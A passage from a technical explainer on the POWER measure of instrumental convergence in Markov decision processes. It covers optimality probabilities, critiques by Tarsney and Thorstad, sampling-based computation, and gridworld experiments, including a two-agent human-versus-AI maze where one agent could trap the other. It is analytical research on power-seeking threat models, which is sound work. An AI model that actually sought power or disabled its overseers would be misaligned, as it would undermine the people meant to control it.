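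At γ = 0.99, taking the detour to $s_2$ is better for 33.5% of goals, and for those goals it adds about 25 to the agent's return on average. For the other 66.5%, it lowers the return by about 0.37 on average, because the agent arrives one step late. An agent that had to choose before it knew its goal, such as one waiting for a random task, should therefore go to $s_2$. Optimality probability describes agents that already know their goals, and about two thirds of them do better by not going to $s_2$.

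At γ = 1, a wasted step doesn't affect the long-run average. If we called a policy optimal whenever it achieved the best long-run average, going to $s_2$ would be optimal for every goal and going to $s_3$ for two thirds of them. The figures are instead 1/3 and 2/3 because the definition takes the limit of the policies that are optimal below γ = 1, and those policies never waste a step.

How this small loss is treated matters a good deal when comparing POWER with other accounts of instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees in which only the final outcome has any utility, so a detour doesn't reduce utility. He also defines convergence directly by what agents choose. He proves that a "random agent", which has a randomly generated utility function and breaks ties by tossing a coin, is more likely than not to choose one position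 over another if the first offers every lottery over outcomes that the second does and some others.

Suppose the final outcomes are settling at $s_2$, $s_3$ or $s_4$, and utilities are IID uniform. A third of random agents like $s_2$ best, so they choose the position that includes it. The other two thirds are indifferent between the positions, and half of them choose the same one by coin toss. Agents therefore choose the position with more options with probability 2/3. In the MDP this probability is 1/3, because that position involves a one-step delay, which makes all the otherwise indifferent agents choose the other one. Both figures are correct, but a claim that agents tend to seek power depends on whether keeping extra options has a downside, such as this delay.

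### Averages and frequencies

A state with more POWER can be less likely to be optimal, even when there is no detour and POWER leaves out no reward. Suppose an agent can go to either of two terminal states. The first has a reward of 1 under 10% of reward functions and 0 under the rest. The second always has a reward of 0.05. At every γ, the first has a POWER of 0.1 and the second has a POWER of 0.05. But the first is optimal with probability 0.1, because the second has the higher reward under the other 90% of reward functions.

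Turner and colleagues contrast the mean of optimal value, which POWER measures, with a kind of "median". To make this exact for two actions, we can take the difference between their optimal values for each goal. One action is strictly better for more than half of all goals exactly when the median of that difference is positive. Apart from the reward on arrival, POWER depends on the mean of the difference, which a few goals with large gains can raise without changing the median.

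This can also happen with IID rewards. Let each state have a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and let γ = 1. One action leads to a choice between two terminal states, and the other leads to a ring of 50 states that the agent must go round forever. The terminal states give a POWER of 0.19, the chance that at least one of them has a reward. The ring gives a POWER of 0.1, since the agent has no choice there. But the ring almost always has at least one reward, so it is strictly better for about 81% of goals, nearly all those where both terminal states have a reward of 0. The ring has about half as much POWER as the terminal states but is about four times as likely to be the better choice.

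Chance can produce a gap even when there is no difference in POWER. Suppose an agent can go to one terminal state for certain, go to another for certain, or toss a coin between two more. Under IID uniform rewards, each of the three actions leads to an expected POWER of 1/2 at every γ. Tossing the coin is optimal only if the average of its two rewards beats both of the certain rewards, which has probability 7/24, or about 0.29. Each certain option is optimal with probability 17/48, or about 0.35. The average of two rewards is seldom very high, so it seldom comes first among several options. (With only one certain option as a rival, each would be optimal with probability 1/2.)

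Gallow reaches a similar conclusion in decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that even if an agent's desires are randomly selected, instrumental rationality favours choices that leave less up to chance. Comparing POWER wouldn't reveal that tendency in the coin-toss example.

A partial remedy is to measure how much each action contributes to the POWER of the present state. At γ = 1, an action's contribution is the probability that it is optimal times the average reward the agent gets when it is. In the graph with the detour, $s_1$ has a POWER of 3/4. Going to $s_2$ contributes 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and going to $s_3$ contributes 1/2. These contributions are in the same ratio as the optimality probabilities, so the detour no longer distorts the comparison.

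But an action that contributes more to POWER still isn't necessarily optimal more often. With the two terminal states that have a POWER of 0.1 and 0.05, the contributions are 0.1 and 0.045, and the larger one comes from the action that is rarely optimal. IID uniform rewards limit this mismatch. If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, then for each action, the average reward when it is optimal lies between 1/2 and 1. An action that supplies 99% of the present state's POWER must therefore be optimal at least 49.5 times as often as one that supplies 1%.

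### When more options settle both questions

A theorem by Turner and colleagues gives conditions under which action a at state s does at least as well as action a′ on both measures for most reward distributions, where "most" is decided by the vote among permutations. The theorem requires the set of visit distributions available to an agent whose policy takes a at s to contain a copy of the set available when the policy takes a′ there. As before, a copy is made by swapping labels in pairs.

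Two further conditions limit what the agent can reach. For optimality probability, the agent must not be able to reach the states beyond a and a′ by taking a third action at s. (An action with the same transition probabilities as a or a′ doesn't count as a third action.) Then a is optimal at least as often as a′ for most distributions, at every γ. For POWER, the agent must not be able to return to s after taking a′. Then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most bounded distributions, at every γ.

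The proof for optimality pairs goals, much as the earlier argument about A and Z paired distributions. If a′ is strictly better than a for some goal, swapping the rewards of the paired states gives a partner goal for which a is better.

Each condition rules out a kind of counterexample. The copy has to match entire visit distributions, so it matches the timing of the options as well as their number. The state Many doesn't contain a copy of Z, because an agent can stay at Z as soon as it arrives but has to leave Many. Two terminal states don't contain a copy of a ring either, so the theorem doesn't cover the example with 50 states.

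The requirement that labels be swapped in pairs excludes the detour. Suppose we try to show that $s_2$ contains a copy of $s_3$ by relabelling $s_3$ as $s_2$, $s_4$ as $s_3$ and $s_2$ as $s_4$. Staying at $s_3$ becomes staying at $s_2$, and going from $s_3$ to $s_4$ becomes going from $s_2$ to $s_3$, so every option after the move to $s_3$ becomes an option after the move to $s_2$. If any relabelling were allowed, the theorem would then imply that going to $s_2$ is optimal at least half the time, which is false. The argument with partner goals needs a relabelling that undoes itself when applied twice. Swapping pairs does this, but the relabelling here moves three labels in a circle, so applying it twice doesn't restore the original labels.

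Tarsney gives a similar result for decision trees without this restriction, and his version is too strong. He says that if one set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, whatever the relabelling. Consider two lotteries over three outcomes:

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| M | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

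The proposition fails for the relabelling that turns outcome 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1. This relabelling turns L into M, so each lottery is a copy of the other, and the proposition implies that agents choose them equally often. But suppose an agent has a utility of 1 for one outcome, picked at random, and 0 for the others. It prefers L if the good outcome is 1 or 3, and M if it is 2, so such agents choose L twice as often as M. If an agent instead has a utility of 0 for one random outcome and 1 for the others, it chooses M twice as often as L. (Tarsney requires some probability density at every utility function, but a distribution very close to either of these meets that requirement.) The proposition is correct for relabellings that swap outcomes in pairs. Tarsney's proof of a stronger result, on sets that have the copy in their interior, relies on the proposition and needs the same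 repair.

The condition about third actions is also necessary. Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors, each with one forced state followed by a terminal state. At γ = 1 with continuous IID rewards, entering either corridor is optimal with probability 1/2. If we add a direct route to the left corridor's terminal state, an agent that prefers that terminal state will enter the left corridor only if its forced state has a higher reward than the terminal state. The corridors are still copies of each other, and their first states still have equal POWER, but entering the left corridor is now optimal with probability 1/6, compared with 1/3 for the direct route and 1/2 for the right corridor.

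Returning to s is forbidden because the list for a′ includes only policies that take a′ every time the agent is at s. If the agent could return, the POWER of the state after a′ would also reflect the option to choose another action on the next visit, and the list would understate what the agent could do from that state.

### Forks in the long run

At γ = 1, only the available recurrent state distributions matter, so agreement is easier to establish. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of these distributions. The result requires that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller one, again made by swapping labels in pairs, and that neither set share a state with any other non-dominated recurrent state distribution.

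Suppose an agent can go to A, C or Z. From A it can stay or alternate between A and B, from C it can settle at C or D, and Z is terminal. This is essentially Turner and colleagues' running example, with two rooms and a shutdown state. With IID uniform rewards and γ = 1, POWER and the probability of being optimal rank the options in the same order.

| Next state | POWER | Probability that going there is optimal |
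|---|---|---|
| C | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 0.47 |
| A | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Z | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.24 |

The requirement that the sets share no state with other options matters when we compare endings instead of actions. Staying at A and staying at Z are copies of each other, but if an agent can only go to A or Z, staying at Z is optimal with probability 5/12 and staying at A with probability 1/3. This is because alternating between A and B also uses A, and is optimal for some goals that would otherwise favour staying at A. Going to A is still more likely to be optimal than going to Z, with probability 7/12, because staying at A and alternating between A and B both start with going to A.

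If every policy ends in a self-loop state and rewards are continuous and IID, each such state the agent can reach is equally likely to be the best. The probability that it is optimal to end in a given group of these states at γ = 1 is therefore the group's share of the total. Turner and colleagues apply this to a gridworld from a standard AI textbook, in which the agent can end up in any of 11 states. For 10/11 of goals, it is optimal to avoid one particular terminal state and to take precautions against being forced into it, no matter how complicated those precautions are.

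The count also gives the right answer in the graph with the detour, as long as we assign each ending to the action that an optimal agent would take to reach it. Going to $s_3$ leads directly to two of the three endings, so it gets 2/3. It would be wrong to count all three endings for $s_2$ just because the agent could reach them from there.

Even where the theorems apply, they don't guarantee that the action with more POWER under a given distribution is also more likely to be optimal under it. They show that at least as many distributions in the orbit give an action more POWER than the alternative as give it less, and that at least as many make it more likely to be optimal as make it less likely. These need not be the same distributions. Take again the terminal states with a POWER of 0.1 and 0.05. Each contains a copy of the other, and swapping their rewards gives the mirror image of the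 original distribution. Across these two distributions, the states are tied on both counts, as the theorems allow, but within each distribution the state with more POWER is optimal only 10% of the time. Under IID rewards the orbit contains only one distribution, so an action that meets all the conditions has at least as much POWER as the alternative and is at least as likely to be optimal.

### Choices without known goals

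Thorstad states the results on POWER and optimality as two theorems and connects them with the sentence "Because states with more options have more power, they tend to be optimal." The detour shows that this explanation can't be right in general. Having more options, in the sense of containing a copy, leads to both more POWER and a tendency to be optimal, but the optimality result needs a separate condition on third actions and doesn't follow from the POWER result.

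Thorstad's main objections, however, don't depend on whether more POWER means more likely to be optimal. In one, he replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the agent can stay in any of them, its POWER at γ = 1 is 100/101 under IID uniform rewards. If the alternative is a room with two states the agent can stay in, entering Dreamland is optimal with probability 100/102. Thorstad argues that if we accept this result, we can remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see the 100 states as much the same, we give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unlikely. Dreamland scores higher than the room on both measures, so he is challenging the distribution over goals, and his objection would remain even if POWER predicted choices perfectly.

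Tarsney addresses the gap more directly. He proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose if all we know is that the distribution of utilities treats every outcome alike. His example has n possible outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the others are equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/(n+2), and each of the others has probability 1/(n+2).

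With ten outcomes, an agent that finds only one outcome bad gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that finds only one outcome good gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Agents that are easy to please therefore prefer the first position, which gives them the power to avoid the worst outcome, while agents that are hard to please prefer the second, which gives them the power to pursue the best.

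POWER can rank every pair of states only after someone chooses a reward distribution. Tarsney's result implies that no such ranking can predict choices under every symmetric distribution, even when detours carry no penalty and no rewards arrive along the way. Choosing the right distribution helps, but it isn't enough. In the example with a steady reward of 0.05, the distribution was known exactly, yet POWER was higher at the state chosen less often.

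Tarsney thinks prediction becomes easier when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no other position can offer more expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without it, and Hub is an example of this exception in an MDP. An agent at Hub can settle in any of the ten states, but it could already do that before going there, so under nine goals in ten it has no reason to go.

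## Computing POWER in larger environments and for imperfect agents

The environments so far have been small enough to calculate POWER by hand. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows, and the usual alternative is to draw reward functions at random, solve the MDP for each one, and average the results.

### Exact values in small environments

The hand calculation generalizes to small deterministic MDPs with IID uniform rewards. One lists the visit distributions available from a state, finds the goals for which each distribution is best, and adds up their contributions.

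A in the small MDP, whose POWER we already know, shows how this works. Only the rewards of A and B matter, so each goal is a point in a unit square. Staying at A is best in the half of the square where A has the higher reward, and alternating is best in the other half. Both halves are triangles, and the average of a linear function over a triangle is its value at the centroid. In the half where staying is best, the centroid has a reward of 2/3 at A and 1/3 at B, so staying is worth 2/3 on average. In the other half the two rewards trade places, and alternating is worth (2/3 + γ/3)/(1+γ). Each half has probability 1/2, so

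$$\mathrm{POWER}(A,\gamma)=\frac12\cdot\frac23+\frac12\cdot\frac{2/3+\gamma/3}{1+\gamma}=\frac{2/3+\gamma/2}{1+\gamma}$$

This is the earlier formula for A, written differently. Turner and colleagues give it for the matching state in their example. They also provide public code that computes POWER and optimality probabilities for small deterministic MDPs with these rewards.

With more states, the square becomes a high-dimensional cube, and the number of pieces can grow very fast. On a 3×3 grid, an agent that can stay or move one cell has 103,680 policies. Many of them share a visit distribution or are dominated, so the computation is still feasible. A connected grid of 220 cells has more than 10⁶⁶ policies, which is too many to list.

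### Drawing reward functions

Sampling avoids the list. For a given γ, the procedure is:

1. Draw a reward for every state from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$.
2. Compute the optimal value of every state for those rewards.
3. Subtract each state's own reward and multiply by (1−γ)/γ.
4. Repeat with N reward functions and average the results for each state.

In symbols, if $R_1,\dots,R_N$ are the reward functions drawn, the estimate is

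$$\widehat{\mathrm{POWER}}(s,\gamma)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V_{R_i}^{*}(s,\gamma)-R_i(s)\right)$$

Suppose the first draw assigns rewards of 0 to Start, 0.4 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.6 to Z, and γ = 0.5. The optimal values are about 0.60, 1.13, 1.47 and 1.20. Subtracting each state's own reward leaves 0.60 for Start, 0.73 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.60 for Z. These are the draw's contributions, since the factor is 1 at this γ.

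The second step takes the most computation. A standard method is value iteration, which first assigns every state a value of 0. Each sweep then replaces each state's value with the state's reward plus γ times the best expected value one step later. After k sweeps, a state's value is the best expected return an agent starting there could get from k rewards.

### Sampling error and numerical error

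Each draw contributes a weighted average of rewards, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the contribution does too, and its standard deviation is at most 1/2. The standard error, the typical random error in an average of N draws, is therefore at most 1/(2√N), or 0.005 for 10,000 draws.

This limit doesn't depend on the number of states, and it is pessimistic. With uniform rewards and 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 0.003 for a terminal state and 0.0009 for a state with nine terminal successors. Halving either error takes four times as many draws.

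A small standard error isn't always enough, though. If each state has a reward of 1 with probability 1/10,000 and 0 otherwise, a terminal state has a POWER of 0.0001. There is a 37% chance that the state gets no reward in any of 10,000 draws, which makes the estimate zero.

Errors in the optimal values also cause errors in POWER. The definition multiplies them by (1−γ)/γ, while the next-state form, which takes 1−γ times the best expected value one step later, multiplies them by at most 1−γ. The last column below gives the number of sweeps of value iteration that guarantees an error of at most 0.001 in POWER with the next-state form and rewards between 0 and 1.

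| γ | Multiplier, definition | Multiplier, next-state form | Sweeps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6,905 |

At γ = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the optimal value can become an error of 0.99 in POWER, which makes the estimate worthless. Value iteration mostly avoids this because its last sweep adds the state's reward, which the definition then subtracts. Values from a neural network lack this cancellation. The next-state form is safer in either case and also works at γ = 0.

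Computation takes longer as γ approaches 1. The rewards that k sweeps leave out have a total weight of γᵏ, so the number of sweeps needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ). If rewards are nonnegative and the values start at 0, stopping early always makes the estimate too low, and more draws won't correct that. A simple rule is to stop once no value changes by more than 0.001 in a sweep. The values may still be wrong by nearly 0.001/(1−γ), but the next-state form multiplies them by 1−γ, so the resulting error in POWER is at most 0.001.

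Deterministic environments need a different calculation at γ = 1. For each sampled reward function, standard graph algorithms can find the reachable cycle with the highest average reward without listing all the cycles.

### Using the same draws throughout

Running value iteration once on a sampled reward function gives a contribution to every state's POWER estimate, so the same draws can be used for all states. Sharing draws also makes comparisons between states far more precise. At γ = 0.99, A has about 0.0008 more POWER than B. With 10,000 separate draws for each state, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.0033, four times the difference. With 10,000 shared draws, the standard error is about 0.000012. Matching that precision with separate draws would take about 80,000 times as many.

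Most of the variation comes from whether the rewards at A and B happen to be high, which affects both states almost equally. The remaining difference is the value lost by starting from B instead of A, which is not negative in any draw.

The same draws should also serve for every γ. Otherwise, random error can make two nearly equal curves appear to cross where they don't. Sharing draws tends to push the errors of neighbouring states in the same direction, so a map of POWER can look smooth even when all its values are slightly too high or too low.

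### Testing the program

Testing the program on states whose POWER is known catches most mistakes. For a terminal state, it must return the mean reward at every γ, which is 1/2 for uniform rewards. If it doesn't subtract the starting reward, it returns 1/(2γ) instead, and if it multiplies by 1−γ without dividing by γ, it returns γ/2. Both wrong values are close to 1/2 when γ is near 1, so the test should include a low value of γ.

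To test whether the program chooses correctly, one can use a state from which the agent can go directly to any of n self-loop states and to no others, since a terminal state offers no choice. Under IID uniform rewards, the program must return n/(n+1), or 0.9 for nine states. A program that averages the rewards before choosing the best policy returns 1/2.

Both tests can be stricter. With shared draws, the terminal state's estimate must equal the average of the rewards drawn for that state, and the other state's estimate must equal the average of the largest of the n rewards in each draw. These should match except for the small error that value iteration leaves, so there is no need to judge whether a discrepancy is due to chance.

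Neither test depends on γ, so a program could pass both and still discount delayed rewards incorrectly. The formula for A can be used to check for this error, since A's POWER should be about 0.611 at γ = 0.5 and 0.588 at γ = 0.9.

### POWER on gridworlds

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, applied this procedure to gridworlds in October 2022. He knew of no earlier experiments with POWER. *Summary of the sequence* presents the results for a single agent on a 3×3 grid, a maze and an irregular grid of 220 cells. At each step, the agent can stay where it is or move one cell, unless a wall blocks the move. Rewards are IID uniform from 0 to 1, and value iteration finds the optimal policy for each draw of the rewards.

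As expected, the centre of the 3×3 grid has more POWER than the corners. In the maze at γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and cells of the same kind have about the same POWER.

The formula for γ = 0 predicts this map without any simulation. Counting its current cell, an agent can be in two cells after one step from a dead end, three from a corridor, and four from a junction with three exits. The corresponding POWER values are 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and raising γ from 0 to 0.01 can change each by at most 0.01. The experiment is therefore a good test of the code, but at this γ it adds little to the theory.

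The post compares two junctions where the agent has the same number of moves. From one, the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the bottom right of the maze, and from the other it can reach any cell in at most 7. Their POWER is about equal at γ = 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the high values are concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze, and the many local junctions no longer stand out. An animation from γ = 0.01 to γ = 0.99 shows that this change is gradual.

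The 220-cell grid behaves the same way. Local features dominate the map for the short-sighted agent, and longer distances dominate it at γ = 0.99. (The post gives the short-sighted agent's discount factor as 0.1 in one place and 0.01 in another.)

The change occurs because a patient agent that can stay anywhere will usually go to one of the best cells on the grid and remain there, wherever it starts. The starting cell matters only because the agent collects poorer rewards on the way. Central cells are closer to the other cells on average, so they have more POWER.

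*Summary of the sequence* describes this as POWER becoming concentrated in fewer cells, and suggests that several far-sighted agents might compete for them. But the colours in the animation run from the lowest to the highest value in each frame, so they show only relative differences, and the absolute differences can become very small.

On the 3×3 grid, the centre has a POWER of 5/6 at γ = 0 and a corner has 3/4, a gap of 0.083. At γ = 0.99, an agent that took a shortest route to the best of the nine cells would average about 0.898 from the centre and 0.895 from a corner. Neither cell can have a POWER above 0.9, the expected value of the largest of nine rewards, so the gap is at most 0.005. Starting in the wrong cell loses an agent only a few steps' worth of reward, so whether agents would fight over the better cell depends on how much they care about that loss.

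The post also claims, incorrectly, that POWER always increases with γ because optimal value does. With nonnegative rewards, optimal value does increase with γ, but POWER multiplies it by a factor that decreases. A's POWER, for example, falls as γ rises.

The claim is correct for these grids because the agent can stay in any cell. It moves only if what follows is worth at least as much as staying, so the value of its remaining path never falls as it goes. Giving later steps more weight therefore can't lower its average reward.

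### Aging and competing agents

A commenter on the post wondered whether babies would have more POWER than adults, since every decision in a finite life closes off some options. The author thought they would and suggested testing this by sending the agent to a "death" state after N turns.

A simple version can be solved by hand. Suppose the agent can move to any of nine states on each of its k remaining turns, then stays in a terminal state forever. If each state includes the agent's age and rewards are IID uniform, the agent's POWER is 0.9(1−γᵏ) + 0.5γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this is about 0.72 with 80 turns left and 0.57 with 20. At γ = 1, it is 1/2 at every age, because only the reward in the terminal state counts.

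Harris also extended POWER to two agents, one representing a human and the other a more capable AI system. Each agent's prospects depend on what the other does, so drawing one reward function and solving one MDP is no longer enough. In a maze experiment, forbidding the agents to share a cell made short-sighted agents agree more about which positions were valuable, and made far-sighted agents disagree more.

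In one case, a far-sighted agent gained from having the option to trap the other in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance, but it preferred to keep its own options open rather than do so. These findings depend on the particular mazes and on how the two agents choose their policies, so they show what can happen but not how common it is.

Gladstone AI released the code as POWERplay on 24 October 2022, according to LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)*. POWERplay estimates POWER, whereas the code by Turner and colleagues computes it exactly. It handles single-agent MDPs and some multi-agent ones. Gladstone AI says that POWERplay can reproduce any figure from the sequence, so readers can use it to check how the maps depend on the number of draws or the colour scale.

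### Winning the lottery

All these calculations assume that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues give an example where this assumption seems wrong. Under some policy, the reader buys a winning lottery ticket, but few people would say the reader has the power to win the lottery.

The POWER of a lottery buyer depends on how the model treats the draw. Suppose there are a million tickets, and the only goal is to win. If the draw takes place after the purchase, every ticket has the same chance and POWER is one in a million. If the organizers have already fixed the winning number, buying one of the tickets is certain to win, and POWER is 1. The buyer doesn't know the number in either case, but in the second it is part of the environment, and the optimal policy uses it.

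The same problem arises whenever a good action exists but the agent has no realistic way of finding it. For example, some combination will open a locked safe, and if a theorem has a proof short enough to type, some sequence of keystrokes will produce it. If POWER counts these as options, it can greatly overstate what a real agent could achieve.

### Replacing the optimal policy

To deal with this, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for imperfect agents. They represent the agent by a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns a policy. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows for that goal. For γ below 1, the new measure is

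$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)(s),\,s'\sim T(s,a)}\left[V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\right]$$

This is the next-state form of POWER with the agent's own policy in place of the optimal one. At γ = 1, the definition fixes the policy that pol returns for γ = 1 and takes the limit of that policy's normalized value as the discount factor approaches 1. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

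The example has a number of actions equal to 1 followed by ten billion zeros. At the start, half of the actions lead to one state, Left, and half lead to another, Right. From Left, half lead to one terminal state and half to another. From Right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that tries actions at random will soon learn to reach three of the terminal states, but it will practically never find the two rare actions at Right.

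With IID uniform rewards and γ = 1, POWER depends on what the agent knows as follows.

| What the agent knows | Start | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The random agent doesn't fit its behaviour to the goal, so it gets the mean reward of 1/2. Once it knows how to reach three terminal states, it goes to the best of them and gets 3/4. An agent that knows all the actions chooses among five and gets 5/6. (If it had found just one of the rare actions, it would get 4/5.)

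The ranking of Left and Right reverses as the agent learns. Ordinary POWER is higher at Right than at Left, but for an agent that doesn't know the rare actions, Right effectively leads to only one terminal state. That agent gains POWER in the new sense by going to Left.

Some properties of POWER can fail when the agent isn't optimal. Under IID uniform rewards, ordinary POWER is never below 1/2, but an agent that misunderstood its goal and always picked the worse of two terminal states would have a POWER of 1/3. Extra options can also reduce POWER. If an agent compares two terminal states correctly but picks at random among a thousand, its POWER falls from 2/3 with two states to 1/2 with a thousand. The theorem that more options bring more POWER for most distributions therefore doesn't hold for every function pol from reward functions to policies.

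One difficulty with this definition is that its policy doesn't change as the agent acts, so a library has no special value as a place to learn unless the states include what the agent knows. Another is that it's unclear what pol should return for goals the agent doesn't have. A commenter on *Summary of the sequence* imagined a superhuman system that is extremely good at making paperclips and useless for anything else. We would normally call this system powerful, but if it acted the same way whatever the reward function, the new measure would give it a POWER of 1/2 under IID uniform rewards, the same as the random agent.

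Ordinary POWER avoids this by ignoring the agent's abilities and measuring only its position. The version for imperfect agents measures position and skill together, so it can answer more practical questions, but a single value doesn't show which of the two is responsible. Comparing several states for one agent, or several agents in one state, partly separates them.

Turner kept this definition in an appendix of his thesis. In one chapter, he drops the assumption of optimality in another way, by proving power-seeking results for a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected towards different goals.

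### When there are too many states to solve

Value iteration computes a value for every state, which is easy for 220 cells but impossible for many ordinary situations. A room with 40 light switches has about a trillion arrangements. One option is to estimate POWER at a state by training an agent that takes a reward function as an input, running it from that state on many randomly drawn reward functions, and averaging the discounted returns from the next step onwards, multiplied by 1−γ.

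This directly estimates POWER for an imperfect agent. Because no policy does better than the optimal one, it also gives a lower bound on ordinary POWER, apart from sampling error. But lower bounds alone don't rank states. If the trained agent gets 0.80 from one state and 0.75 from another, the second state may still have more POWER, because the agent may fall further short of optimal there. In a deterministic environment with IID rewards, counting the states reachable at each step gives an upper bound. The ranking of two states is reliable if one state's lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

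Recent research on environments of this size has concentrated on empowerment, and Harris's gridworld estimates still appear to be the main published ones of POWER itself. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to estimate and increase empowerment in continuous environments and in Craftax-Classic, a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. One of its experiments varies how rewards are rescaled, comparing full normalization throughout training, no normalization, and a schedule that changes the amount of normalization during training.

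The schedule made no significant difference to the training metrics in the continuous environments, but in Craftax-Classic, normalizing throughout significantly lowered the empowerment the agents learned to achieve, as measured by a learned classifier. *Scaling Empowered Agents* reports that the schedule was critical in Craftax-Classic for learning value functions that give lower bounds on the potential empowerment.

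These results concern a different measure, but a learned estimate of POWER could be just as sensitive to the details of training. A sensible check before trusting such an estimate in a large environment is to run the same training method on a small grid, where value iteration gives the correct answer, and see whether the two methods rank the cells in the same order.
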